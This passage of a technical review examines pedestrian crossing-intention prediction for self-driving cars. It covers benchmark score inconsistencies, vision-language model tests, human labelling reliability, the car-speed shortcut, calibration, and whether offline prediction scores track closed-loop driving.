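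Published rankings are even less reliable on JAADall, because two tables give different scores for the same models. PCPA, the model Kotseruba and colleagues proposed with their benchmark, has an accuracy of 83% in Landry and Akhloufi's table but 77% in Rahman and colleagues'. A 2022 model by Bai and colleagues has an F1 of 0.77 in one table and 0.64 in the other, so whether ADAPT beats it depends on which table is right.

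The scores also depend on training a separate model for each dataset. When Landry and Akhloufi trained one version of TrajFusionNet+ on both datasets, without the car's speed as an input, its F1 fell to 0.77 on PIE and 0.65 on JAADall.

Average scores give little information about hesitation in particular, but Ashayer and colleagues describe one case. Their model estimated a 40% chance of crossing for a pedestrian who had paused near parked cars, and marked the case as unusually uncertain. On PSI 2.0, another collection of street videos, leaving out the 20% of cases that the model marked as riskiest raised its accuracy from 71% to 75%. A car has to respond to every pedestrian, but it can slow down when the forecast is unreliable. To use this model, the car would first have to produce the model's inputs, which in PSI come partly from people's written descriptions of gaze and hesitation.

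### Asking a general-purpose model

Vision-language models, which learn from large collections of images and text, can answer written questions about a video. Researchers can therefore ask one whether a pedestrian will cross, without training it specifically to predict crossings.

*Seeing Beyond Frames* (Zambare, Thanikella and Liu, 2025) tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro on 16-frame clips from JAADbeh, asking whether the pedestrian would be crossing one second later. Gemini was right 64% of the time when a box marked the pedestrian, and 73% when the prompt also described the car's speed. The paper presents the 73% as a new best result, ahead of specialised models at 70%.

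Gemini and the specialised models seem to have been tested on different mixes of cases, which weakens the comparison. Gemini's precision of 0.96 and recall of 0.69 imply that about 80% of its test cases were crossings, while the specialised models' scores imply a share closer to two-thirds. Always predicting "crossing" would have been right about 80% of the time on Gemini's cases, more often than Gemini was. Gemini's predictions were still informative, as it predicted a crossing for 69% of the pedestrians who crossed and only about 11% of those who didn't. But in the example that Zambare and colleagues print, Gemini's explanation is that the pedestrian has already walked onto the crosswalk, so the example is a poor test of reading hesitation.

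Azarmi and colleagues tested how the wording of a prompt affects how accurately OpenAI's GPT-4V predicts a pedestrian's intention. Their first prompts described the task and asked about the pedestrian's intention. They then added instructions to look at posture and orientation, and finally the car's speed. A program generated variations of the prompts and kept those that worked best on practice cases. Accuracy on those cases rose from 54% to 62% with the posture instructions. It reached 64% when the prompt gave the speed as a single number, and 72% when it described how the speed had changed over time. Prompts that used vague words such as "desire" and "tendency" did worse than those that named something visible.

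GPT-4V was right on 74% of the test cases from JAAD and 81% of those from PIE. A specialised model called PIP-Net reached 91% on PIE. On a third dataset GPT-4V led PIP-Net by 74% to 73%, a difference of about one case in 94. These results contradict Azarmi and colleagues' own conclusion that larger general models consistently beat specialised ones. GPT-4V also had to predict only 16 frames ahead, about half a second, which is probably easier than the standard task.

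*Decoding Pedestrian Crossing Intention from Egocentric Vision via Vision Language Models* (Li, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested smaller models that anyone can download. The videos show the pedestrian's own view in a virtual-reality experiment where people walked through a space shared with automated shuttles. After two seconds of video, the model had to predict whether the person would cross or yield in the next second.

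| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Always predicting the commoner outcome | 57% |
| Vision-language models without extra training | 57–63% |
| Specialised model trained on these videos | 73% |
| Vision-language models trained on these videos | 78–79% |

The extra training changed only a small set of added parameters. Li and colleagues tested the models on people who weren't in the training data, so the models couldn't succeed by learning individual habits. Adding data on the pedestrian's gaze and movement raised accuracy further, to about 83%. The researchers counted a person as crossing if she stayed above a certain speed for most of the next second. Her current speed is a strong clue to that, which may explain part of the gain. A car also couldn't directly observe what the pedestrian sees or exactly where she is looking.

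Asking a model to reason step by step lowered accuracy from 63% to between 57% and 59%, and each answer took two to four seconds instead of a third of a second. The car in the running example has only 2.9 seconds to watch the woman before it must brake. In their written reasoning about one case, the models treated a shuttle as still moving when it had stopped to let the pedestrian cross. Azarmi and colleagues had found step-by-step prompts the most effective, so the benefit may depend on the model and the data.

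Li and colleagues tested multimodal models with only two to eight billion parameters, which is small by current standards, so their results are weak evidence of what the strongest models can do. The 2025 tests are also dated, because Google and OpenAI have replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4V with much stronger systems.

### From a forecast to a decision to yield

Even if a car could predict perfectly whether a pedestrian will cross, it would still have to decide whether to yield. Waymo's patent *Pedestrian intent yielding* (Mneimneh, Dorsey and Yan, 2024; US patent 12,084,088, granted in September 2024) describes a method that separates the two questions. The method starts with a prediction of how likely a pedestrian is to intend to cross within some future period. A second model combines that prediction with information about the pedestrian and the car to score how likely it is that the car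 should yield because of her intent. The system uses this score to decide whether to yield before the car reaches the place where she would cross. The patent is not evidence that Waymo's cars use this method today.

*Pedestrian Crossing Intent Yielding* (2023), a patent application with a similar design (US 2023/0062158), describes a network that takes recent laser scans, camera images, a road map and the pedestrian's past movement, and produces separate scores for whether the pedestrian intends to cross and whether she will. In the training data, the crossing label depends on what the pedestrian did. The intent label can be positive even for someone who waited, for example if she crossed at what a human labeller judged to be her first safe opportunity.

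With two scores, the system can represent a person who wants to cross but will probably wait for the car. The application then allows the car to continue, or to brake if a courteous driver would probably yield. A car that relied only on the crossing score might never give the woman at the kerb a chance to cross. It would drive on because it predicted she would wait, and its prediction would count as correct even though she waited only because it drove on.

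## Can people tell what a hesitant pedestrian intends, and what are their labels worth?

A model that scores intention has to learn from labeled examples. A video shows whether a pedestrian crossed, but not what she intended. Rasouli and colleagues considered it infeasible to record the true intentions of the people in the PIE dataset, because that would have required interviewing them on the street and watching what they did after the car had passed. Researchers therefore use substitutes for true intention, and a model learns to predict whichever substitute they choose.

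### Where the labels come from

The easiest substitute for knowing what a pedestrian intended is recording what they did next. *PSI* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2021) gives the LOKI dataset as an example. *When Do They Cross?* (2025), a study of how predicted intentions and crossings relate in time, notes that many models assume actions directly reflect intentions. This method labels everyone who gives way as having no intention to cross. The label also depends on the driver's choice, because the same pedestrian in the same state of mind can get one label if the car stops and the opposite label if it drives on.

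JAAD's annotators instead followed a rule. They labelled bystanders (people who didn't interact with the car or seemed irrelevant to it) as not intending to cross, and everyone else as intending to. Rasouli and Kotseruba helped create JAAD but refuse to use these labels, because they consider the process obviously biased and nobody validated the results by experiment. The rule also has no label for uncertain cases. A woman who watches the car while waiting for a friend would probably count as intending to cross.

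Each intention label in PIE is an average of viewers' answers. Rasouli and colleagues showed people clips of about three seconds and asked, "Does this pedestrian want to cross the street?" Viewers answered on a five-point scale from a definite no to a definite yes. Five people in a laboratory watched all 1,842 clips, and more than 700 people online supplied another ten answers per clip.

On a measure of consistency where 1 means perfect agreement, the laboratory panel scored 0.97 and the online panels 0.93. These figures describe panel averages, in which individual errors partly cancel out. The usual formula for converting the reliability R of an average of k ratings into the reliability of a single rating is

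r = R / (k − (k − 1)R)

It gives about 0.87 for one laboratory viewer but only 0.57 for one online viewer. Even perfect agreement wouldn't show that the viewers were right, since they could all misread a person in the same way.

Only two of the 432 people whom viewers judged not to want to cross did cross in front of the car, so a "no" from the panel is a very good sign that a person won't. A "yes" is a much weaker sign that they will, since only 512 of the other 1,410 people (36%) did.

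For the PSI dataset, Jing and colleagues asked the narrower question of whether the pedestrian intends to cross the car's path at a particular place before the car gets there. They randomly selected 196 encounters from more than 3,000 in which the car and the pedestrian would at some point have collided if both had kept going. The recordings came from a study that filmed the journeys of 110 ordinary drivers for a year.

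From a pool of 74 licensed drivers aged 19 to 77, between 9 and 24 people judged each 15-second video of an encounter. The video paused when the pedestrian first appeared, and the viewer chose "cross", "not cross" or "not sure". The viewer then went through the rest frame by frame and marked every point where the pedestrian's intention seemed to change. They had to explain each change in writing, covering the pedestrian and her goal, other road users, the road and social norms.

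PSI can show a pedestrian's intention changing during an encounter, which a single average can't. But Jing and colleagues report that viewers divided an encounter into only 1.2 stretches on average, so most of them must have kept one judgement throughout. The pedestrians' intentions may have been that steady, or the viewers may have been reluctant to change their answers because each change meant more writing.

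### One question in three wordings

People may also stick with an answer because they expect things to stay as they are, a tendency called status quo bias. Elahi, Li and Tian (2024), in *Exploring Collective Theory of Mind on Pedestrian Behavioral Intentions*, tested whether this affects judgements of pedestrians. They chose 24 street videos, three from each of eight types of situation. The types differed in whether the pedestrian was walking or standing, whether she then continued or switched, and whether the location had traffic controls such as signals and crosswalks. They cut each video one, three and five seconds before the moment of interest, which produced 70 usable trials.

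Elahi and colleagues recruited 120 car owners online and split them into three groups of 40. One group predicted what state the pedestrian would be in after the given time. Another predicted whether she would change state, for example from standing to walking. The third predicted whether she would continue as she was. Each trial received ten answers per wording, and the researchers counted the trial as correct for that wording if at least five of the ten were right.

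That scoring rule counts a five–five tie as a success, so ten people tossing coins would get a trial "right" 62% of the time. The last column of the table shows roughly what each group would have scored if its members had given the same mix of answers but assigned them to pedestrians at random.

| Question | Answers predicting no change | Single answers correct | Trials correct | Trials correct if answers were random |
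|---|---|---|---|---|
| What state will she be in? | 76% | 51% | 53% | 54% |
| Will she change state? | 46% | 52% | 67% | 62% |
| Will she continue? | 73% | 49% | 51% | 55% |

Elahi and colleagues conclude that asking about change reduces the bias and makes the crowd more accurate. The table clearly shows less bias, with the share of answers predicting no change falling from 76% to 46%. The evidence for better accuracy is weak. Individual answers were right about half the time under every wording. The crowd that considered a change got 47 of the 70 trials right, while random answers with the same lean would have got about 43, give or take four. In the researchers' own test, the improvement over the "continue" wording narrowly missed statistical significance.

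The abstract makes the improvement look larger than it was. It gives 53% as the accuracy for predictions one second ahead and compares it with 79% for the reworded question. In the results table, 53% is the average over all three time spans, and the matching average for the reworded question is 67% (79% at one second, 58% at three and 64% at five). The 79% represents 19 correct trials out of 24, and someone guessing by coin toss would do at least that well about one time in 16. People may well be able to see a change coming a second ahead, but this experiment is too small to establish it.

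For pedestrians who were standing still, the reworded question made the crowd expect movement too often. The crowd identified 15 of the 16 who were about to walk, but also predicted that half of the 18 who stayed put would start walking. The crowd did better at places with traffic controls (75%) than without them (59%), though with so few trials this difference wasn't significant either.

Expecting no change is also more reasonable than the experiment suggests. Elahi and colleagues arranged for about half the pedestrians to change state, and the viewers had no way of knowing that. On a real street, a person standing at the kerb will usually still be there a second later. Expecting no change does the most harm in the rare case that matters for driving, when the person is about to step out.

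The experiment measured predictions of walking and standing, so it doesn't show whether viewers can tell whether someone wants to cross. A woman who starts walking along the pavement counts as having changed state, whether or not she wants to cross. The experiment does show that a few words can shift the answers by 30 percentage points. PIE's question, whether the person wants to cross, also mentions the change, which may have encouraged viewers to say yes.

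### What viewers look at

People are confident about which clues they use. *Head movements predict pedestrian crossing decisions earlier than walking speed*, by Theisen, Bergen and colleagues, describes a 2008 experiment in which observers watched traffic videos and explained how they judged whether someone would cross. Head movements made up 28% of the clues they mentioned, the person's way of moving 24%, and the traffic only 16%.

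*Pedestrians at the kerb* (Schmidt and Färber, 2009) then tested such clues by hiding them. Observers watched videos of real traffic and said whether the pedestrian would cross in the next moment. Different versions masked the head, the legs, the whole body or the surrounding scene. Observers made more errors only when the whole body was hidden, leaving only the pedestrian's path visible. Masking the head alone made no significant difference, even though it was the clue people had mentioned most. Observers can apparently rely on the rest of the body when they can't see the head.

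This result is a reason to be cautious about the explanations in PSI, because what viewers considered a good reason may not be what produced their judgement. Using the explanations as model inputs also risks circularity. If a viewer wrote "she is hesitating" to justify the answer "not cross", a model given that explanation already has much of the label. The model by Ashayer and colleagues, which gets some of its inputs from written descriptions in the dataset, reaches an F1 of 0.90 on the first version of PSI. The best model that Jing and colleagues tested used video and was right only 63% of the time, though the two results come from different versions of the data.

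Head movements carry information about whether a pedestrian will cross, whether or not observers need them. Theisen and colleagues had 36 people walk towards virtual roads on a treadmill that let them move in any direction, and analysed data from 32 of them. The cars kept a constant speed whatever the walkers did. During the first three seconds after a car could come into view, how much people turned their heads predicted, with an AUC of 0.71, whether they would cross ahead of it, compared with 0.64 for their walking speed. After that, walking speed was the better predictor, and it was almost perfect by the time they reached the kerb.

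People who went on to cross looked at the car and then checked the other direction, while people who waited mostly kept watching the car. Theisen and colleagues think those who crossed had made up their minds before that second look, two to three seconds after the car could first appear. They stepped over the kerb at around 5.5 seconds. If Theisen and colleagues are right, the decision came roughly three seconds before the crossing, and a label based on the crossing would mark the decision too late. The advantage of head movements wasn't always statistically significant when the researchers smoothed the data differently. The participants were also walking, so the woman who has already stopped may reveal less about what she intends.

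### Are people better than machines?

People did better than algorithms in early comparisons. In *Will the pedestrian cross?* (Keller, Hermes and Gavrila, 2011), human observers predicted whether a pedestrian would keep walking or stop, less than a second ahead, better than any of several algorithms.

In a later test, the gap had mostly closed. Wirth, Krane and colleagues, in *What Does a Good Prediction Look Like?*, showed 32 people 22 traffic videos and asked them to mark where a pedestrian would be 2.5 seconds later. On average, their guesses were further off than a neural network's, though they predicted direction slightly better. They were also too sure of their answers. Overconfidence is a particular problem for labels, because a viewer who picks "definitely yes" on little evidence hides doubt that a car's software would need to take into account.

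Elahi and colleagues suggest that people's accuracy falls less than algorithms' when predicting further ahead. They compare their crowd's 58% accuracy at three seconds with that of a published algorithm, which fell below 59% beyond two seconds. But the two figures come from different videos, and the tie rule helped the crowd, so the comparison is weak evidence about which is better.

### What disagreement means

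When viewers disagree about a pedestrian, some of them may have made a mistake. Of the 138 people Elahi and colleagues recruited, 18 failed checks as easy as saying whether a scene was filmed at night. PIE's online viewers were also less reliable than the laboratory panel, and since both groups watched the same clips, the difference seems to come from carelessness or poor viewing conditions. If disagreement is mostly noise, the remedy is to collect more votes and trust the majority. An "unsure" label would then be a defect in the data and should have less weight in a model.

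Jing and colleagues tried a version of this remedy by using disagreement to give uncertain cases less influence in training. Their model's accuracy rose from 60.3% to 61.7%. This small gain doesn't prove that the disagreement was noise, because training on clear cases first could help even if the unclear ones showed people who were truly undecided.

Viewers disagreed more about some clips than others, whereas careless errors should be spread fairly evenly. In PIE, the ten clips whose average answer was exactly in the middle showed people close to the kerb or already on the road who were distracted by a phone or a companion. Bus stops near crossings also caused confusion. In PSI, average disagreement stayed below 20% in more than 58% of encounters, but over 30% of encounters had a moment when no answer got even half the votes. The options were "cross", "not cross" and "not sure", so each must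 have received some votes at that moment.

Disagreement among viewers shows that the scene was hard to read, but not that the pedestrian was undecided. A man waiting for a bus knows he doesn't want to cross, even if viewers disagree about him. Viewers can also miss real indecision. A woman unsure whether to take a gap in traffic may stand so still that every viewer confidently says "not cross". In PSI, some disagreement also comes from timing, because viewers placed the same change of intention at different moments. Two viewers who agree that she decided to cross will still disagree during the interval between their marks.

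Researchers would need the pedestrian's own account to find out how much of the observers' disagreement reflects the pedestrian's indecision. Onkhar and colleagues had people hold down a key whenever they felt safe. Researchers could have pedestrians in a simulator do the same whenever they intend to cross, then show the replays to observers. If observers disagreed most when the pedestrians kept pressing and releasing the key, that would be evidence that the disagreement reflects indecision. This check is easier with AI agents, because researchers can ask the user what they wanted.

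Until someone runs that test, the safest reading of a split vote is that people with this view of the scene can't tell what the pedestrian intends. A car can treat that as a reason to slow down, but an "unsure" label doesn't show whether the pedestrian is undecided or hard to read.

PIE averages its viewers' answers, so five viewers who are sure a pedestrian wants to cross and five who are sure she doesn't produce the same score as ten who choose the middle of the scale. The size of the "unsure" group also depends on the cutoff researchers choose. Rasouli and colleagues considered about 3% of the clips borderline. Rasouli and Kotseruba used the middle third of the scale and counted 220 of 1,834 pedestrians (12%) as unsure. The models they tested sorted pedestrians into the three groups with only 41–45% accuracy when each group counted equally, compared with 33% for guessing. PSI keeps every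 viewer's answer, so researchers can separate shared doubt from confident disagreement before training a model.

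## Where do the predictors fail, and does a better score mean better driving?

Whether a pedestrian crossed in front of the car is a fact, unlike a panel's opinion of what she wanted. But a model can predict crossing from cues that stop being reliable once the model helps drive the car. The best-documented of these cues is the car's own speed.

### The driver's reaction in the data

Human drivers drove the cars that recorded the PIE dataset. When drivers saw someone about to step out, they slowed down, and the sensors recorded the drop in speed. The car's speed therefore gives a model the driver's judgement of the pedestrian. This makes speed a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the data without reflecting what the model is supposed to infer.

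Azarmi, Rezaei and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Importance in Pedestrian Intention Prediction*, trained a model on only the car's speed. With no information about the pedestrian, it reached an AUC of 0.83, where random guessing would score 0.5. Three of the study's five full models have lower published AUCs on the PIE dataset, although they also use images, body pose and the pedestrian's position.

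The researchers then tested how much the full models depend on the car's speed. In scenes where the driver had slowed and the pedestrian crossed, they replaced the car's speeds with speeds from scenes where the car had kept a constant speed. AUC fell by 12.8%, although nothing about the pedestrian had changed. In the reverse test, they gave slowing speeds to scenes where the car had kept its speed and nobody crossed, and AUC fell by 7.8%. AUC compares people who cross with people who don't, so each figure must also include pedestrians from the other group. That makes the size of the drops, though not their direction, hard to interpret.

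The models did badly when the driver's behaviour suggested that the pedestrian wouldn't cross. In 17 cases the pedestrian crossed while the car was accelerating, and each of the five models recognised between two and seven of them. VMIGI, which has a published accuracy of 92% on PIE, recognised five. In another 28 cases the pedestrian crossed while the car had a green light, typically because the car was turning into the road she was crossing. The best model recognised 13. These are small groups, and Azarmi and colleagues looked for situations where failure would be dangerous, so the figures don't describe average performance.

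The car's speed can also be a legitimate clue, since many pedestrians cross because they see the car slowing. But in a recording, the driver is also reacting to the pedestrian, and swapping speeds can't separate the two effects.

The difference matters when software drives, because the car's speed then depends on the prediction. Suppose the car approaches the woman at the kerb at a steady 30 km/h. The steady speed lowers the predicted chance that she will cross, which makes the car less likely to slow down. If the car brakes for something else, the predicted chance rises, though nothing about her has changed. Speed was so informative in the recordings because it reflected a human driver's independent judgement, which is missing when software drives.

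Azarmi and colleagues tried replacing speed with the rate at which the distance between the car and the pedestrian changes, but this didn't improve the results. PCPA, one of the five models, had a best AUC of 0.81 with the new feature, compared with a published 0.86. Swapping values between scenes lowered AUC by 6.9% and 4.8%, less than before, but that is weak evidence that the shortcut had gone. When a person stands still well ahead of the car, the distance between them shrinks at almost exactly the car's speed, so the new feature carries much the same information. It is also noisier, because an algorithm has to estimate the distance from images.

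Recent models still rely on the car's speed. When Landry and Akhloufi removed it from TrajFusionNet+, the share of actual crossings that the model correctly predicted on PIE fell from 88% to 76%. On JAADall, which describes speed only in words, the share rose slightly, from 82% to 84%. On PIE, the model forecasts the car's speed, which amounts to predicting what the human driver will do.

Body pose contributed little to these models' predictions, even though posture is among the few direct signs of what someone standing still means to do. When Azarmi and colleagues shuffled one input at a time among the pedestrians, accuracy fell by 9.1% for the box around the pedestrian, 5.1% for the car's speed and only 1.3% for pose. Pose estimates are unreliable when a person is far away or partly hidden.

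### Speed, posture and the base rate

Rasouli and Kotseruba tested four models on both intention and action, and intention was much harder to predict. They scored the models by average precision. To calculate it, researchers rank the samples from most to least likely to cross. For each actual crossing, they find the share of crossings among the samples ranked at least that high, then average those shares. A random ranking scores about the base rate, the share of all samples that are crossings.

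The best model for predicting action, PedFormer, scored 0.88 on PIE, where a random ranking would score 0.28. For intention, the best average across the three groups (crossing, not crossing and unsure) was 0.46, where a random ranking would score 0.33. The intention score is lower partly because the viewers' judgements contain noise that no model can predict.

PedFormer's score for crossings also falls steeply as the car goes faster, from 0.95 when the car is stationary to 0.16 above 30 km/h. Some of this drop may reflect a lower base rate rather than a loss of skill, since people crossed in 79% of the samples with a stationary car and in under 4% of those above 30 km/h.

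The table shows how much of the fall the base rate can explain. The fourth column estimates what PedFormer would score if only the base rate changed and the model always separated people who cross from people who don't as well as it does when the car is stationary. The estimate assumes that the model's scores for the two groups follow overlapping bell curves of equal width.

| Car's speed (km/h) | Crossings | Random ranking | Same skill as when stationary | Actual score |
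|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary | 792 of 1,002 | 0.79 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 0–5 | 170 of 359 | 0.47 | 0.83 | 0.88 |
| 5–10 | 102 of 364 | 0.28 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| 10–20 | 87 of 835 | 0.10 | 0.47 | 0.73 |
| 20–30 | 79 of 1,206 | 0.07 | 0.37 | 0.41 |
| Over 30 | 25 of 692 | 0.04 | 0.26 | 0.16 |

On this estimate, the base rate alone would lower the score from 0.95 to 0.26. Only the remaining drop to 0.16 reflects worse separation, and even that is uncertain because the 25 crossings are overlapping video clips that may show only a handful of people.

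PedFormer separates the two groups better when the car is moving at 5 to 20 km/h than when it is stationary. The shortcut may be part of the reason, because a stationary car's speed is always zero and gives no clue to who will cross, while a car slowing from 20 km/h gives a strong one. SFGRU, an older model that makes less use of movement, scored only 0.28 between 10 and 20 km/h.

The base rate explains the low scores at higher speeds, but it doesn't make the warnings more useful. A driverless car on a fast street would also meet few people who are about to step out, so most of its warnings would be false alarms. It would also have the least time to wait for better evidence, because stopping distance grows faster than speed.

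Posture gives a similar result. PedFormer scored 0.93 for walking people and 0.82 for standing people, and Rasouli and Kotseruba conclude that standing people are harder to predict. But 51% of the walking samples were crossings, compared with 18% of the standing ones. If the model could tell who will cross equally well in both groups, the same calculation gives a score of about 0.78 for standing people. The actual score is slightly higher, so it isn't evidence that the model is worse at predicting what standing people will do.

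Standing does make intention harder to predict. The same model scored 0.54 for people walking and 0.42 for people standing, where a random ranking would score about 0.33 for both. The model can often predict whether someone like the woman at the kerb will cross in front of this car, presumably with help from the traffic light and the car's speed, but it predicts whether she wants to cross only a little better than chance.

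### Predictions that change from moment to moment

A car makes a new prediction many times a second, and successive predictions about the same person can disagree. Rasouli and Kotseruba gave their models half-second video clips ending between one and three seconds before each pedestrian crossed or went out of view. They scored the predictions for each pedestrian in two ways. One averaged the model's confidence over all the clips, and the other counted a pedestrian as correct only if the model was right on every clip.

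PedFormer was right about 91% of PIE's pedestrians on the first measure and 80% on the second. So for 11% of them, its average prediction was right but at least one individual prediction contradicted it. For the other three models, this share was between 13% and 16%. PedFormer's F1 score, which penalizes both missed crossings and false alarms, fell from 0.82 on the first measure to 0.65 on the second for PIE, and from 0.64 to 0.28 for JAAD.

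Some of these changes may be reasonable. The label records only how the encounter ended, so if the woman at the kerb decided not to cross and then changed her mind, a model that correctly followed her decisions would fail the strict test. The test can't distinguish such cases from random fluctuation.

Either way, a car that acted on every change in the prediction would brake, release the brakes and brake again. That would confuse a pedestrian watching its speed to see whether it will yield. Averaging the predictions would steady the car, but averaging over two seconds uses most of the 2.9 seconds it has to watch her.

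### Other streets, other datasets

Models may also learn patterns specific to one dataset. In *Assessing Cross-dataset Generalization of Pedestrian Crossing Predictors*, Gesnouin, Pechberti and colleagues (2022) trained each of eleven methods separately on PIE, JAADbeh and JAADall, then tested it on the datasets it wasn't trained on. They left out the car's speed, which only PIE includes, so the speed shortcut can't explain their results.

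Every method did considerably worse when transferred between the PIE and JAAD datasets. Some did worse than random guesses weighted by how often pedestrians crossed. The only successful transfer was from JAADall to JAADbeh, which is unsurprising because JAADbeh is a subset of JAADall. The ranking of the methods also changed. Networks built to recognise human actions in general did about as well as those designed for pedestrians, and no method was clearly best.

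The share of pedestrians who cross is 28% in PIE, 62% in JAADbeh and 19% in JAADall. These differences could explain some of the loss in F1, but not the losses in AUC, which doesn't depend on that share. Gesnouin and colleagues also averaged the predictions of three copies of one network, each trained on a different dataset. On PIE, the copy trained on PIE had an AUC of 0.72, but averaging its predictions with those of the two copies trained on JAAD lowered the AUC to 0.64.

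Those methods date from 2022 or earlier, but in 2026 Landry and Akhloufi found a related weakness in TrajFusionNet+, which did worse when trained jointly on both datasets without the car's speed. Removing speed lowered F1 by 0.06 on PIE and 0.02 on JAADall, and joint training lowered it by another 0.04 on PIE and 0.06 on JAADall. In the same test, a 2022 model by Yang and colleagues predicted that every pedestrian in JAADall would cross.

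This test was easier than the one in 2022 because the models had trained on examples from both datasets. If people in the two datasets gave the same clues, the extra examples should have helped. Either the clues differ between datasets or the models learned something else, such as how a particular camera frames the street.

Researchers know even less about conditions that the usual datasets leave out. Takken and You (2026) point out in *NightSteps* that crossing predictors learn mostly from daytime footage and that little is known about how well they work in the dark. To allow testing at night, they collected dashcam video from six cities after dark. They tried it with Gemini, ChatGPT and human viewers, so we don't yet know how the specialised models perform on it.

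### Can a car trust the stated probability?

A car needs an accurate probability that a pedestrian will cross to decide whether slowing down is worthwhile. Correctly ranking pedestrians by how likely they are to cross isn't enough. If a model assigns many pedestrians a 20% chance of crossing, about 20% of them should cross. This agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies is called calibration.

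Gesnouin and colleagues measured it with the expected calibration error. They sorted predictions into groups by how confident the model was, compared each group's average confidence with the share of its predictions that were right, and averaged the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of predictions in group b and n is the total. If a model is 90% confident about 100 pedestrians and right about 80 of them, that group has a gap of 0.10.

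Two models with nearly the same AUC can differ greatly in calibration. On JAADall, a general video network called C3D had an AUC of 0.70 and a calibration error of 0.03. SPI-Net, which was designed for pedestrians, had an AUC of 0.71 and a calibration error of 0.22. The two would look almost equal on a leaderboard that showed only AUC, but a car that relied on SPI-Net's probabilities would often brake too much or too little.

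Pre-training helped. Trained from random settings, one network had a calibration error of 0.205 and an AUC of 0.55 on PIE. When the researchers first trained it on a large collection of sports videos, the error fell to 0.026 and the AUC rose to 0.72. The sports videos were unrelated to road crossing but far more varied than the pedestrian data.

Temperature scaling, a common method for correcting calibration, was less dependable. It divides the model's raw outputs by a constant, chosen on a separate set of examples so that confidence matches accuracy. It gave the lowest average error, 0.042, when training and test data came from the same dataset. Averaging predictions from models trained on all three datasets doubled the error to 0.085. A constant that corrects overconfidence on one set of streets may be wrong for another. In the mixed test, a method that represents uncertainty in the network's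 last layer had an error of only 0.042.

The mixed test only roughly represents a new city, because one of the three models had always trained on the dataset in question, and averaging itself changes confidence. Gesnouin and colleagues also gave errors on the rarer outcome more weight in training, which distorts probabilities, as it does in ADAPT. Some of the miscalibration therefore came from how they trained the models. A developer could correct that part, but would still have to check the correction on each new kind of street.

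### From prediction scores to driving

All these tests use recordings, so the model's predictions can't change what happens next. In a closed-loop test, the car acts on its predictions and must then respond to the results. Developers could rely on the cheaper recorded tests if better predictions always meant better driving.

Studies of this question mostly use path forecasts, not yes-or-no predictions of crossing. The usual measure is average displacement error, the average distance between a road user's predicted and actual positions.

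*What Truly Matters in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving?* (Tran, Wu and colleagues, 2023) tested eight prediction methods in a simulated car. They ranged from a simple rule that everyone keeps a constant speed to modern neural networks. Each method was used with two planners, a simple one and one that accounts for uncertainty and other people's reactions. The car drove 50 scenarios per method among pedestrians, cyclists and vehicles, and received a combined score for safety, speed and comfort. The recorded data came from the same simulator, so differences between simulated and real streets couldn't affect the comparison.

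A useful error measure should have a strong negative correlation with driving quality, since smaller errors should go with better driving. The figures that Tran and colleagues report imply the following correlations:

| Where they measured the error | Simple planner | Sophisticated planner |
|---|---|---|
| In recordings | about 0 | +0.65 |
| While the car drove on the predictions | −0.77 | −0.51 |

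With the simple planner, prediction error on recorded data was no guide to how well the car drove. With the sophisticated planner, the car tended to drive better when it used prediction methods with larger errors, but with only eight methods this could easily be chance. Error measured while the car was driving was a much better guide.

Tran and colleagues calculate that what they call the dynamics gap explains 77.0% of the mismatch between a model's error on recorded data and how well the car drives with the simple planner, and 70.3% with the other. The gap arises because a prediction changes how the car drives, which changes what other people do, and the model then has to predict people in situations that the recording never contained. For example, a model that correctly predicts that the woman at the kerb will wait for a driver who keeps going may be wrong about her once a driverless car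 slows down.

However, the explanations for the mismatch overlap, so the percentages aren't shares of separate causes. With the simple planner, scoring each method on the best of several forecast paths removed 70% of the mismatch without any closed-loop test.

Computing time also affected the driving score. When the planner had to work in real time, the constant-speed method scored best, at 0.75, while HiVT, a modern transformer that takes 24 times as long to run, scored 0.62. When the planner had 30 times as long, HiVT scored 0.75 and the constant-speed method 0.76. Simulated road users may be easier to predict by simple rules than real ones, so this result doesn't show that constant-speed forecasts would be good enough on a street.

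*Closing the Loop* (Bouzidi, Schlauch and colleagues, 2025) reached a similar conclusion with newer predictors and a different simulator. More accurate predictors didn't always produce better driving, and in some cases versions with up to 86% fewer parameters did as well or better. The other road users in this test replayed their recorded movements whatever the car did, so the dynamics gap as Tran and colleagues describe it can't be the whole explanation.

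Bouzidi and colleagues give steadiness over time as one reason, but Tran and colleagues found that it had little connection with driving quality. Differences between the planners may explain the disagreement. One planner in the 2025 study uses only each road user's most probable path, so the car's plan may change abruptly when a different path becomes the most probable.

### Better recorded tests

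A test based on recorded driving can measure more than distance from the true path. *NAVSIM* (2024) introduced a test in which the car plans a few seconds of driving from a recording. A simulator then moves the car along that plan while everyone else follows the recording. The score rewards progress, comfort and a safe time margin to other road users, and it falls sharply if the car causes a collision or leaves the drivable area. *NAVSIM* found that this score consistently matched closed-loop results better than an older score.

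Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) checked this in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* by comparing published results for complete driving systems. For eight systems, the NAVSIM score had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the score in Bench2Drive, a closed-loop simulation. A rank correlation of 1 means that two tests put the systems in the same order.

For seven systems with displacement errors, the paper reports a rank correlation of −0.36 between displacement error and closed-loop driving performance, which wasn't statistically significant. The values in its table give about −0.14. Displacement error is a poor guide to driving performance on either figure.

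SafeDrive, the most informative exception, had the best collision record of the eight systems in the recorded test and ranked third overall, but fell to fifth in the closed-loop test. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to its caution, because Bench2Drive penalises cars that drive too slowly or run out of time. The same could happen with pedestrians. A car that stops for everyone at the kerb looks very safe in a four-second recording, which is too short to show how much it delays traffic.

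Progress scores in the recorded test correlated more strongly with the closed-loop ranking (0.83) than collision-avoidance scores did (0.45). This doesn't mean that progress matters more than safety, because all eight systems scored between 97.8 and 99.5 out of 100 for avoiding collisions, which leaves little to distinguish them, and the closed-loop score itself penalises slowness. Eight systems is also a very small sample, and the same system's closed-loop score can vary by about five points from run to run.

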